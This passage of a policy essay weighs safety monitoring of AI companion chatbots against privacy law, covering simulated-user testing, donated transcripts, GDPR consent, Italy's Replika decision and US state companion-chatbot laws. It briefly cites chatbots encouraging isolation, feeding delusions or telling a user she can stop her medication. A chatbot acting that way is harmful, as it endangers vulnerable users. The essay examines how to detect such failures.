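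Simulations can also miss harms. Seven turns, or the 15 that Juneja and Lomidze allowed for each scenario, are too few to reproduce a relationship of several months. A test can show that a chatbot encouraged a simulated user to withdraw from her friends, but because those friends don't exist, it can't show whether a real person would have withdrawn. And the scenarios contain only the dangers that researchers thought of or found in earlier work.

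Simulated users are most useful when an operator updates its chatbot. The operator can run the same 1,300 scenarios on the old and new versions and compare the failures before releasing the new one. This reduces the need to keep old conversations for comparison, though a small sample of real ones would still help show whether the scenarios resemble what people write.

### Transcripts that users choose to share

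Some people are willing to give researchers their real conversations, which contain information that simulations lack. The studies of delusional spirals and of Replika's replies to distress both relied on donated transcripts. Researchers also collect conversations that people have made public. One dataset that Akpinar and colleagues used contains 2,123 excerpts from Replika conversations that 1,038 people had posted on Reddit.

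People presumably post the exchanges they find funny, touching or alarming, and cut the dull parts. Those who donate transcripts to a study of harm have usually been harmed. Both tendencies make bad behaviour look more common than it is. But donations can also miss some of the worst cases, because someone who still believes her chatbot is a persecuted angel is unlikely to send the transcript to a psychologist, and people who feel ashamed of what they wrote may never share it.

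An operator could invite a random sample of its users to let a researcher read their messages. It could compare those who accept with everyone else on facts it already has, such as age and how often they use the service. It couldn't compare how candid the two groups are, and people may confide less when they know a researcher will read what they write.

Donated transcripts are useful for discovering new harms and checking whether a detector works on real conversations. Liao and colleagues found that CompanionGuard's score for distinguishing safe from unsafe replies fell from 77 on their own simulated dialogues to 59 on the Reddit excerpts. An operator that had tested it only on simulations would have overestimated how well it works.

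A volunteer who donates her chat logs can consent for herself, but not for the husband or sister she has written about. Researchers still have to remove details about other people and protect what is left. Even so, collecting logs from a few hundred willing donors intrudes on privacy much less than keeping everyone's.

### How much monitoring would a sealed service allow?

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, starts from the user's side. He is a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, and he proposes that chatbot companies offer a "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive conversations, beginning with health. It would be a clearly marked part of the service with strict defaults:

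- The company does not train models on the conversations or use them for advertising.
- Anything the chatbot remembers stays inside the sealed part, where the user can see and delete it.
- The company deletes conversations quickly, apart from a short window for security and preventing abuse.
- Staff do not read random samples. They see a conversation only in exceptional cases that meet set criteria, and the company logs each time they do.

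Christakis wants technology to enforce as much of this as possible, so that users don't have to rely on a promise. He points to two systems that already serve ordinary consumers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes AI requests inside protected hardware and keeps nothing afterwards, and Meta runs a similar system for WhatsApp.

He anticipates the objection that people would use a sealed service to hide abuse. In response, he proposes limiting the service to health and wellbeing and keeping narrow automated checks for dangers such as an imminent threat of self-harm, with the option of human review in the most serious cases.

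Several kinds of monitoring would still be possible without keeping full transcripts. Software could show a crisis notice, since it can read the message in the same place the chatbot does. It could also check replies for risky behaviour and report only totals, with random noise added if necessary. Testing with simulated users would work exactly as before, and a user could press a button to send one bad conversation to the operator.

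The operator would lose the random sample, which is the best way to learn what the automated checks miss. This would affect the conversations where a mistake matters most. Volunteers could make up for some of the loss, but the operator would still know less about its failures than a company that reads a few thousand chats a month. Human review also requires someone who can decrypt the text. If only the user holds the key, the operator has to rely on what the software does during the conversation, or on the user to share it. Christakis accepts that encryption involves trade-offs with safety monitoring and leaves the balance to each company.

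His proposal would need changes for a companion service because he has general chatbots in mind, where a health section can refuse questions about anything else. A companion that refused to discuss a user's day would serve her poorly. Most of what people tell a companion is also sensitive, so the operator would probably have to apply the sealed defaults to the whole service and ask users to opt in to looser settings.

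### Matching the methods to the harms

Live checks, simulated users and simple counts together give an operator much of what it needs to find faults in its chatbot. But the operator cannot use them to answer a complaint about one user's conversations, because that requires a saved record of what was said.

| Method | One reply or session | Harm over weeks | A fault after an update | New kinds of harm | A complaint or a death |
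|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live detection | Yes, with many misses | No | Yes, from counts of flags | No | No |
| Reply-only detection | Only if the reply is harmful in itself | Yes, if the operator links the results | Yes | No | No |
| Running score | No | Yes, for known patterns | Only while the classifier stays the same | No | Shows a trend, not the words |
| Clio-style summaries | Only common problems | Only if the software summarises linked sessions | Yes, for common faults | Yes, if common | No |
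| Differentially private counts | No | Rates only | Yes, unless the fault is rare | No | No |
| Simulated users | Yes, before customers meet it | Barely, in tests so far | Yes, by repeating the same test | Sometimes | No |
| Donated transcripts | Yes, for the donors | Yes, for the donors | Rarely enough of them | Yes | Only if someone kept a copy |
| Sealed Mode with automated checks | Yes, for dangers the checks cover | Only from stored labels or scores | From totals and simulated users | Only from volunteers | Only if someone kept a copy |

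## Consent, sensitive data and users' rights to see and delete logs

An operator that keeps only flagged conversations and a small sample must still decide whether to ask users' permission, what to tell them, and what to do when they want to see or delete the text. Asking permission may not be enough to respect users, because many companion users are in a poor position to say no.

### What the OECD principles require

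Paragraph 7 of the current OECD Guidelines calls for a person's knowledge or consent only "where appropriate", which can allow collection without consent. In the memorandum published with the original text, the OECD's experts treated knowledge as the minimum and accepted that getting consent is sometimes impractical.

The OECD's experts gave criminal investigations and the routine updating of mailing lists as cases in which an organisation might need neither a person's knowledge nor their consent. Safety monitoring isn't much like either, because an operator has no police powers and reading about a user's overdose is far more intrusive than correcting her postcode. So on the OECD's terms, an operator may monitor conversations without consent but should not do it in secret. The experts also aimed the OECD paragraph at hidden tape recorders and at deceiving people into supplying information.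 A chatbot comes close to such deception if it assures a user that nobody else can read the conversation when staff can.

The openness principle, in paragraph 12, requires an operator to make it easy to find out what data it holds and why. The experts saw this as a precondition for access, since people can't ask for a record they don't know about. A user can scroll through her chat history but can't tell that her account also has a safety score or a moderator's note, so the operator should list these records in its notice.

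Paragraph 13, on individual participation, gives people the right to see their data in an intelligible form, to be told why an organisation has refused a request, and to challenge the data it holds. The experts called access and challenge perhaps the most important privacy safeguard, though not an absolute one. They wanted organisations to handle requests routinely, without legal procedures. They suggested that a doctor could act as a go-between for medical records. An operator might need a similar go-between before it tells a user that its software rated her a high suicide risk.

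The OECD Guidelines are weaker on deletion than many users would expect. An organisation has to erase data only if the person's challenge succeeds, and even then she doesn't choose the remedy, which could be a note that she disputes the record. The expert group that drafted the Guidelines sympathised with the idea of giving people reasons for any adverse decision based on their data, but thought it too broad. An operator could therefore refuse to delete an accurate and relevant log, or suspend a user without explanation, and still follow the Guidelines. The GDPR goes further, with a right to erasure in Article 17 and a right to object in Article 21.

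### Can an attached user say no?

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Consent isn't freely given if refusing would leave the person worse off.

Users of AI companions have trouble giving consent that is both informed and freely given. On her first day, a user can easily leave, but she doesn't know what she will end up telling the chatbot. A year later she knows what is in the log, but refusing new terms may mean losing a companion she talks to every night. Azam, Karim and Das (2026), in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, conclude that asking for consent only once, at sign-up, is a poor fit for these services because people often make their most sensitive disclosures after trust and attachment have formed.

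Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, describe Replika users who considered themselves married to their chatbots and confided every detail of their day. They suggest that such users may put up with more intrusion to keep their companion, but this is an inference, since the study didn't measure what anyone would tolerate. Azam and colleagues quote a user who admitted to being "very addicted" but planned to leave if the platform demanded an ID. Attached users can therefore refuse, but they lose more by refusing than casual users do.

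Someone who has just written that she has taken an overdose can't sensibly weigh up a consent form. If monitoring depended on her consent, the operator would also have to stop when she withdrew it, and she might withdraw it because she didn't want anyone to intervene.

Under the GDPR, children can consent to online services from age 16 by default, though member states may lower this to 13. Below that age, a parent has to consent or authorise the child's consent. The OECD's experts also accepted that someone else could represent a minor. This gives the operator valid consent, but the child may be talking to the companion about that same parent. A child who knows that her parents approved the monitoring may also assume, rightly or wrongly, that they can read the results.

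Consent works much better when a user can refuse without losing her companion. For example, an operator can ask her to donate a transcript, let staff read one bad conversation, or join a study that links her sessions over several months. It should ask when the question arises, so she knows which conversations are involved. For monitoring that applies to everybody, a consent box is slightly dishonest, because the operator won't accept a refusal. It would do better to explain the monitoring plainly and justify it on other grounds.

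### Notices that nobody reads

Consent also fails because people ignore the forms, as the law professor Fred Cate argues in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* (2006). He also argues that lawmakers reduced a broad set of principles to notice and choice. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, cut the OECD's eight principles to five and later stopped treating one of those, enforcement, as essential. It then focused on getting websites to post privacy policies and suing those that broke them. A company could put nearly anything in its policy, however unfair, as long as it followed the policy.

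His figures suggest that few people read privacy notices or act on them. In 2002, about 0.3% of Yahoo's users read its privacy policy, and the share rose to only 1% during a public dispute over changes to it. By July 2001, American financial institutions had mailed about 2 billion notices letting customers opt out of certain data sharing. By mid-August, fewer than 5% of customers had opted out. In a survey that September, 35% of people couldn't remember receiving a notice, though the average American had received at least a dozen.

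These numbers are old and come from banks and web portals. Some of the people who did nothing may not have minded. But people downloading a companion app seem unlikely to read the terms more carefully than bank customers do.

Cate proposes instead that lawmakers target specific harms with rules that companies and customers can't waive by agreement, as they do elsewhere in consumer protection. For companion logs, a law could forbid operators from using safety records for advertising, whatever users had agreed to, so that users would be protected without having to read any terms.

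His argument weakens the case for consent more than the case for notice. Even if no user reads a privacy policy, a journalist, a regulator or a state attorney general can compare it with what the company does. An operator therefore can't drop its notice on the grounds that users ignore it.

Woodrow Hartzog, an American law professor, summed up his view in the title of a 2017 article, "The Inadequate, Invaluable Fair Information Practices". In an essay adapted from it, IAI News' *Privacy the dark side of control*, he describes control as vital but scarce and easily diluted. He argues that too many choices leave people bewildered and ready to agree to anything. He wants privacy rules to reserve control for when it works best and to hold companies accountable for the rest.

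On that approach, a companion operator would ask users about a few important things, such as whether staff may read a linked history, but would take responsibility for the classifiers itself rather than ask users to approve each one. In *The U.S. Urgently Needs a Comprehensive Privacy Law*, Hartzog and Richards (2021) call for legislation that goes beyond the Fair Information Practices. They have also proposed a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, which would stop companies from using people's information against them. An operator with such a duty couldn't study a user's loneliness in the safety logs to work out how to keep her subscribed, even if she had agreed to it.

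Hartzog's position seems stronger for companion services. The purpose, security and access principles are still useful when nobody reads the policy, but they do less to protect people from a product designed to make them confide in it.

### What users object to

Azam and colleagues collected 2,909 posts about privacy from 79 Reddit communities devoted to companion apps, covering the year to November 2025. They found four recurring complaints:

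- **Demands at the door.** Users resented requests for ID documents, selfies or access to their email from what they saw as a place to talk to fictional characters.
- **Growing sensitivity.** People came to regard their chats as something like a diary. One compared stored memories to having surveillance at home while talking to friends.
- **Confusing signals.** Badges, policies and the app's behaviour seemed to contradict one another, and users often concluded that somebody was watching them.
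- **Trouble leaving.** One user cleared a chat, switched off its messages and archived it, and still got notifications from the bot on most days.

Another user discovered in the middle of a conversation that a companion had saved memories about a traumatic experience. The user asked the chatbot to delete everything, got little sympathy, and deleted the account. Learning about retention this way is much more upsetting than reading about it in a policy.

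The researchers searched for posts containing words such as "privacy" and "delete data", so their sample can't be used to estimate how many users worry about these things. Henriksen and colleagues took a broader sample of 111 posts and 4,401 comments from the main Replika community and found few direct discussions of privacy. Their code for privacy has a count of 29, compared with 223 for explicit content. Most of the users who mentioned privacy were uneasy, and some feared advertising or blackmail. Others wanted to give Replika more data, including from their calendars and health apps.

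Neither study shows what companies do with the data, and people who post on Reddit may not resemble other users. Still, the findings are reasonably compatible. Users rarely think about privacy while the relationship is going well, but care about it a great deal when something reminds them that a company is involved.

### When people stop talking

One Replika user told the community that they had become hesitant to discuss intimate topics because they feared judgement or new rules at a vulnerable moment. Henriksen and colleagues treat this self-censorship as a privacy issue. It is also a safety problem, because an operator can't detect a danger that the user chooses not to mention.

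Suppose 50 users in danger would tell the chatbot. A live check that stores nothing detects 60% of those disclosures, so the operator reaches 30 people. Adding stored histories and human review raises the detection rate to 80%, so the operator reaches 40 people if all 50 still talk. If 15 of them keep quiet because strangers might read their messages, the operator reaches 28. At these detection rates, the extra monitoring reaches fewer people than the live check alone once more than a quarter of those who would have spoken keep quiet.

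The 15 also lose any help the conversation gave them, including a helpline notice. Some of them may have told no one but the chatbot.

Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. The Replika user was talking about sexual role-play, and fear of judgement over that may not carry over to suicidal thoughts. The Elon survey described earlier is evidence against this effect, since many people confided in chatbots despite doubting that the conversations were private. People are more likely to say they would stop talking than to actually stop. An operator could measure the effect by telling some users about a planned change before others and comparing only the counts of how often each group mentions distress.

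Monitoring users without telling them would breach the openness principle, and it would avoid the problem only until somebody found out. Operators would do better to choose monitoring they can describe honestly without frightening people. Being told "Software checks this message and doesn't keep a copy" will probably silence fewer users than being told "Our staff may read your conversations to keep you safe".

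### Legal grounds other than consent

European law lets an operator process ordinary personal data without consent if it has another legal basis. For safety monitoring, the most likely basis is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. To rely on it, the operator must pass the three-step test described earlier, which ends by balancing the operator's interests against the user's. The article calls for particular care when the user is a child.

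Making a chatbot safer is a legitimate interest. A live check that stores nothing would probably pass the balancing test, as would a copy of a flagged exchange that omits the user's name and is deleted after staff review. A complete archive would probably fail before reaching that test, because the operator doesn't need it. A user can also object under Article 21. The operator must then stop processing her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. Objecting gives her less power than withdrawing consent would, but the operator must still respond to her.

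Companion logs are also subject to a stricter rule, Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits processing data about health, sex life and several other sensitive subjects unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of them. The operator can't easily separate the sensitive messages from the rest. In a 2023 case about Facebook's owner, Meta, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the prohibition covers the whole set. A single message about depression could therefore bring an entire log under the prohibition.

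Four of the exceptions might help an operator:

- The user has given explicit consent.
- The processing protects someone's life or other vital interests, and the user is physically or legally incapable of consenting.
- The operator needs the data for a legal claim.
- A law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest and provides safeguards.

The vital-interests exception is narrow. It could cover someone who has lost consciousness, but a person who is still typing can usually consent, even if she is desperate. The legal-claims exception doesn't justify routine monitoring. So unless a country has passed a suitable law, the operator must rely on explicit consent, which is weakest when users are desperate. In 2006, Cate criticized European regulators for enforcing laws built on consent while doubting that some people, such as employees, could give it. Companion users are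 in a similar position.

A partial solution is to use the consent request that the chat itself already requires. Under Article 9, an operator that runs a companion in Europe has to ask for explicit consent to handle what users say about their health and sex lives. It seems fair for that request to include a clearly described live check, since the check reads the same text at the same moment and changes only the reply. Keeping a copy for later review is a separate step, and users should be able to refuse it and go on chatting. If governments think this leaves too many faults undiscovered, they can write a narrow law on keeping flagged conversations.

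The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, for which an organisation doesn't have to carry out the balancing test. The list includes safeguarding vulnerable people, which the Act defines as protecting them from neglect or from physical, mental or emotional harm, or protecting their well-being. Everyone under 18 counts as vulnerable.

This ground covers an adult only if the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect that she needs care and support, is suffering or at risk of harm, and cannot protect herself because of those needs. An operator could use it to act on a conversation that suggests all three, but would struggle to use it to scan every adult on the service, because it has no reason to suspect that most of them meet these conditions. The ground is much wider for children. The definition covers protecting a type of person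 as well as a particular person, so an operator could arguably rely on it to look for faults that endanger teenagers.

The processing must still be necessary, and the new ground doesn't remove the restrictions on sensitive data in Article 9 of the UK GDPR. To process that data, an operator would need a further condition, such as the safeguarding condition in the Data Protection Act 2018. That condition allows processing without consent if the person can't give it, if the organisation can't reasonably be expected to obtain it, or if asking for it would undermine the protection. It also requires a substantial public interest. Together, the two provisions make it easier to help a child in danger, but neither authorises keeping logs permanently.

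### The Replika decision

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied some of these rules to a companion service. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It lifted the order conditionally that June. In its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante assessed the service as it stood on the day of the original order.

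Luka had not identified a legal basis for each thing it did with users' data. Its privacy policy mentioned providing the service, users' consent, and being "otherwise authorized" by law, but didn't connect any of these to a particular activity. It gave no basis for using data to develop the language model. Luka later told the regulator that it relied on its contract with users for the chat and on legitimate interests for developing the model. The assessment it submitted had no date and didn't work through the legitimate-interests test.

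The policy was also available only in English and gave no storage periods. Luka told the Garante that it kept data for as long as it considered reasonably necessary to give users a "safe, enjoyable and successful experience". An operator could use that standard to justify almost any period. The Garante ordered Luka to specify how long it stores data, or how it decides this.

Luka said that Replika was for adults but asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block users who said they were children. Luka added an age check after the 2023 order, and the Garante found that a user who had been refused could still get in by browsing in private mode and entering another email address.

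The Garante dropped one charge, about children's consent. It reasoned that because Luka didn't offer the service to minors, the company had no duty to find a legal basis for processing their data. This reasoning does little for the minors who were using the app, but the Garante dealt with them under the rules on data minimisation and data protection by design.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release *AI* (2025), which mentions a pending appeal. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model.

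Other operators can learn less from the decision than the fine might suggest. The Garante punished Luka for failing to name its legal bases but did not decide whether the ones it later named were good enough. It also did not rule on Luka's argument that users who volunteer sensitive information thereby give explicit consent. That argument looks weak, because telling a chatbot about a miscarriage shows that a person wants to talk about it but does not show that they agree to a company storing it.

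The Garante also criticised Luka for doing too little monitoring. The company had promised to analyse users' language for signs that they were under 18, but its software reacted only when users said so outright. The privacy regulator was therefore asking Luka to analyse conversations more closely, which software can do without keeping any record. For example, it can look for a mention of homework and then ask the user to confirm her age.

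### A user deletes flagged evidence

Users' right to delete logs can conflict with the search for faults. Suppose a companion tells a user that she can stop taking her medication, and software flags the reply for review. That evening, before staff have read it, she deletes the conversation because it embarrasses her.

| Principle | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Collection limitation | The operator should have told her before she wrote anything that a flagged copy might outlast the chat. |
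| Data quality | It keeps only the reply and the messages needed to understand it. |
| Purpose limitation | Staff may use the copy to correct the fault, and for nothing else. |
| Security safeguards | The copy sits apart from the live service, where only a few reviewers can open it. |
| Openness | The delete screen tells her that a copy remains, why, and until when. |
| Individual participation | She can see the copy and challenge it. |
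| Accountability | The operator records its reasons and can prove that it deleted the copy on time. |

None of the principles requires the operator to keep the chat history or the memory entries drawn from it. The operator kept both for the user's benefit, and she no longer wants them, so it should delete them at once.

It is harder to say whether the operator must delete the flagged excerpt. Under the GDPR, that depends on its legal basis for keeping it. If the operator relied on the user's consent and she withdraws it, it must erase the excerpt unless it has another valid ground. If it relied on legitimate interests and she objects, it must show a compelling reason to keep the excerpt. Investigating a chatbot that tells people to stop their medication is probably a compelling reason for the few days a review takes, but investigating a slightly rude reply is not. Because the excerpt concerns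 her health, the operator also needs an Article 9 exception in either case, so in practice the decision may be hers.

An operator can greatly reduce the conflict by having staff read the exchange, write an invented version, and test whether the chatbot makes the same mistake with a simulated user. If it does, staff no longer need the real user's words. Otherwise, they may have reason to keep the excerpt a little longer, since it is the only evidence of the fault.

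If the operator removes a user's name from an excerpt and no longer knows whose it is, it can't show her the excerpt or delete it at her request. It could store the link between the excerpt and her account separately, where nobody on the review team can see it, and destroy both the link and the excerpt when the review ends.

A user may come to regret deleting a conversation. If she later falls ill, she might want to prove what the chatbot told her, and the conversation is evidence against the operator, which therefore has an interest in seeing it deleted. Under the GDPR, people who need data for a legal claim can ask a company to keep it without using it, instead of erasing it. The delete screen could therefore offer three choices: delete everything, delete the chat but allow a short review, or download a copy first. Most people will press the first button they see, so the operator shouldn't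 hide full deletion behind the other two options.

### After a user's death

The OECD Guidelines don't mention dead people's data, and the GDPR doesn't cover it, though member states can make their own rules. Italy lets relatives use a dead person's access and deletion rights for family reasons that deserve protection, but people can forbid this in writing for online services. Most US states have adopted a model law on digital assets that puts the person's own instructions first. If the person left none, an executor generally can't read their private messages. Lawmakers wrote the model law with email and social media in mind, and how it applies to conversations with a company's own software is unclear.

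Families can have strong reasons to read a user's logs. Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned from her ChatGPT conversations what she had hidden from them. But another user might have confided in a chatbot because her family was the problem. The logs will often also describe friends, partners and siblings, who have their own privacy rights.

The fairest way to decide who may see a user's conversations after her death is to ask her in advance. An operator could let each adult name someone or choose that nobody may see them. This is one of the few questions about the logs that a user can answer freely, because she can keep using the companion whichever she chooses.

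If a user dies without leaving instructions about her logs, the operator shouldn't give her family the whole history on request, and it shouldn't be the only judge of whether its chatbot was at fault. A coroner or a court could have an independent reviewer read the relevant weeks and tell the family how the chatbot responded when she was in danger. The family might learn less than they wanted, but they wouldn't have to read everything she had chosen not to tell them.

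## Whether chatbot safety laws require logs to be kept

Twelve US states now have laws on companion chatbots. All of them require operators to look out for users in danger, but few require operators to keep what those users wrote, and those requirements are narrow. This limits how far an operator that wants to keep conversations can argue that safety laws force it to. The OECD principles allow uses of data that the law authorises, so a statute requiring transcripts would settle much of the question of whether an operator may keep them.

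### Four separate duties

A chatbot safety law can require an operator to do four different things:

- **Detect** signs of danger, such as a message about suicide.
- **Respond**, usually by referring the user to a crisis line.
- **Count and report** how often this happens and describe the procedures.
- **Keep transcripts** of what the user and the chatbot wrote.

A live check and a counter are enough for basic versions of the first three. Here is how the duties appear in the four state laws that matter most for logs:

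| Law | Detect | Respond | Count and report | Keep transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Yes | Crisis referral | Yearly count to a state office | No |
| California SB 1119 (children) | Yes | Referral, plus a further step if the danger is imminent | Audit summaries | Yes, for some conversations about self-harm |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Yes | Referral, then "additional intervention" | Yearly count, published online | No |
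| Colorado HB 26-1263, with draft rules | Yes | Referral and escalation | Yearly count, with accuracy figures | No, but the state may ask for records |

### California's first law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits an operator from letting its chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, the operator must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols. The report may not contain identifiers or personal information about users.

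An operator can produce that number with a simple counter. But the first report will cover 2026, so an operator that has not been counting may have to reconstruct the number from stored conversations.

The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define the phrase. The best-known methods, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, are sets of questions that someone asks a person. A classifier that infers suicidal thoughts from a chat about a bad week at school has to be tested on real conversations before anyone can call it evidence-based. An operator could argue that it needs its own users' conversations for that test, but volunteers could supply conversations instead.

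### Adam's Law

Governor Newsom signed California's second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, and most duties start that July. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that keeps children out avoids most of the other duties.

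The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces along with earlier drafts, requires a risk assessment only before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. Accounts differ on whether the law requires one every year because the earlier drafts did.

This timing weakens the case for logs, because a chatbot that nobody has used yet has no conversations to examine. The operator must summarise its evaluations of several harms, describe its methods, and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice. Old logs might suggest what to test for, but the assessment depends on tests. One of the harms the operator must consider is a "highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights", so an operator that keeps a large archive of children's chats should arguably assess the archive as well.

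The law also requires an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. Operators with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and this exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps. An audited operator must keep the documentation its auditor needs while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward.

"Documentation" probably doesn't include transcripts. If it did, this would be a huge retention duty. The auditor's report has to cover policies, internal controls, safeguards and the testing behind them, and the legislators wrote "record of a conversation" elsewhere when they meant transcripts. The law also lets the operator restrict what an auditor may copy or take away, partly to protect individual privacy. Still, an operator that hands its auditor a folder of real chats may make them part of the documentation, so showing them on screen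 would be wiser.

Adam's Law contains one duty to keep transcripts. It applies when an operator has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". It is unclear whether the conversations must have caused the harm or may simply be how the operator learned of it. The operator must then keep, for at least three years, any record of the child's conversations that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, and may not delete the child's account during that time.

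This is targeted retention of the kind the CJEU has preferred. A specific event triggers it, and it covers only the relevant conversations of one child. It also has gaps:

- The operator has to preserve "any record", which seems to mean any record that still exists. Nothing in the provision requires it to have stored the conversation in the first place. If it learns of a death six months later and has already deleted the chats, it has nothing to preserve.
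- When danger is imminent, the operator may connect the child directly to a helpline instead of telling a parent. The duty to preserve refers to having "provided notice", so an operator that chooses the helpline may not have to keep anything unless the child later comes to serious harm.

An operator could close both gaps by keeping recent conversations for a short time and preserving the relevant ones whenever it finds an imminent threat. A court might also read the provision more broadly than its wording suggests. In either case, the provision would not require operators to archive every child's conversations.

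Other provisions affect logs without requiring any. By default, the operator must switch off "persistent conversational memory", meaning the chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones, and only a parent can switch it back on. The company can still keep full logs of a child's conversations while this memory is off. For users aged 16 and over, the law expressly allows stored chats that the user can reopen, if nobody uses them to build a lasting profile. The definition of memory also excludes information needed for the child's safety, so an operator could keep a record of earlier warning signs.

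The other provision forbids operators to sell children's data and limits other uses of it. Among other purposes, operators may use the data when necessary to protect "user safety, security, or service integrity". This allows some safety monitoring but does not require operators to store the data. The quoted phrase is also as vague as the purpose statements that European regulators reject.

### The other states

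*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of all twelve states, but was written just before Adam's Law was signed. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI, and to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer people to help. Some laws require more, such as Washington's, under which protocols must also cover eating disorders (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*).

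Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require operators to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. These provisions come closest to requiring some memory of what a user said earlier.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires the operator to draw on clinical expertise in deciding how the chatbot helps a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. If the user does so ten minutes later, the app still has the conversation. If the app showed the crisis line on Monday and the user returns on Thursday, it needs a record of that referral. A date or a running score is enough, and neither includes what the user wrote.

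Colorado's rules may require more. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) counts crisis signs as repeated if they recur throughout a user's interactions with the service. Under the draft, operators should also reconsider a user's age based on what the user says, including "recurring discussion" of school. An operator can't recognise a recurring sign without some record of the earlier ones, though again it could store a label instead of the conversation.

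The draft's reporting rules put more pressure on operators to keep text. An operator would have to report its total number of conversations, to put the number of referrals in context, and the share of referrals that went to people who had actually expressed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. To calculate that share, a person or program would have to review the messages that triggered the referrals. The operator would also have to explain how it finds cases its software missed. The Department could ask for records, source materials or a demonstration to verify any part of the report, and the operator would have 30 days to comply.

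The draft doesn't require operators to keep the message behind a referral until the report for that year is due. For a referral made in January 2028, the report is due in July 2029, so a cautious lawyer might still advise keeping the message for at least 18 months in case the Department asks about it. The operator could instead check the referral within days, record whether it was correct, and delete the text. Checking about 1,100 randomly chosen referrals would estimate the share that were correct to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence, however many referrals there were. The Department could remove this reason for keeping messages by confirming that it will accept an estimate from a sample.

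The draft leans towards deleting children's data. A minor's account would by default keep nothing from earlier sessions for personalisation, and the operator couldn't train on the child's data. Another clause lets operators keep data to meet legal or safety obligations, but only for the "minimum period necessary".

The rules are not yet final. The Department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, and the rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Privacy and consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center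 (EPIC), asked for stronger rules.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but most companion chatbots probably don't count as high-risk. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and their providers must keep those records for at least six months. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and border control, but not companionship. The list also includes emotion recognition based on biometric data, so a companion chatbot that judged a user's mood from her voice might qualify, though one that used only her typed words ordinarily would not. A chatbot sold as a medical device could also be high-risk.

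Even for those systems, "logs" means records of events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act doesn't expressly require the full text of every conversation. The EU appears to have postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

The duty to report serious incidents, such as deaths, is similarly limited. One version applies to providers of high-risk systems, and another requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. The second could cover a suicide linked to ChatGPT. A small companion app that rents its model from another company would not normally have this duty, though the model's maker might ask it for information. Under either version, the operator has to document the incident, but that does not justify storing the conversations of users who were not involved in one.

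China's rules on human-like AI services require providers to pay much closer attention to users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and a final version appears to have taken effect in July 2026. The draft's requirements were far more intrusive than showing a helpline. Providers had to be able to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, a member of staff had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

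Yet the same draft let users delete their chat history and required providers to get separate consent before training models on it. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, but these record network operations and security incidents. A 2023 regulation on generative AI forbids providers from unlawfully retaining inputs that could identify a user. The word "unlawfully" gives the authorities considerable discretion, and Chinese operators may also face informal demands. But the written rules do not require companies to keep a complete archive of conversations, even though the government wants them to monitor users' moods.

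### Do auditors and courts need the transcripts?

An operator could still argue that the laws make retention necessary in practice, because nobody can check whether its reports are accurate once the conversations are deleted.

The argument is somewhat persuasive because the required counts provide so little information. Suppose two hypothetical services each have 10 million conversations a year, including 5,000 that involve suicidal thoughts, and each makes at most one referral per conversation.

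| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct referrals | 4,500 | 950 |
| Share of referrals that were correct | 45% | 95% |
| Cases missed | 500 | 4,050 |

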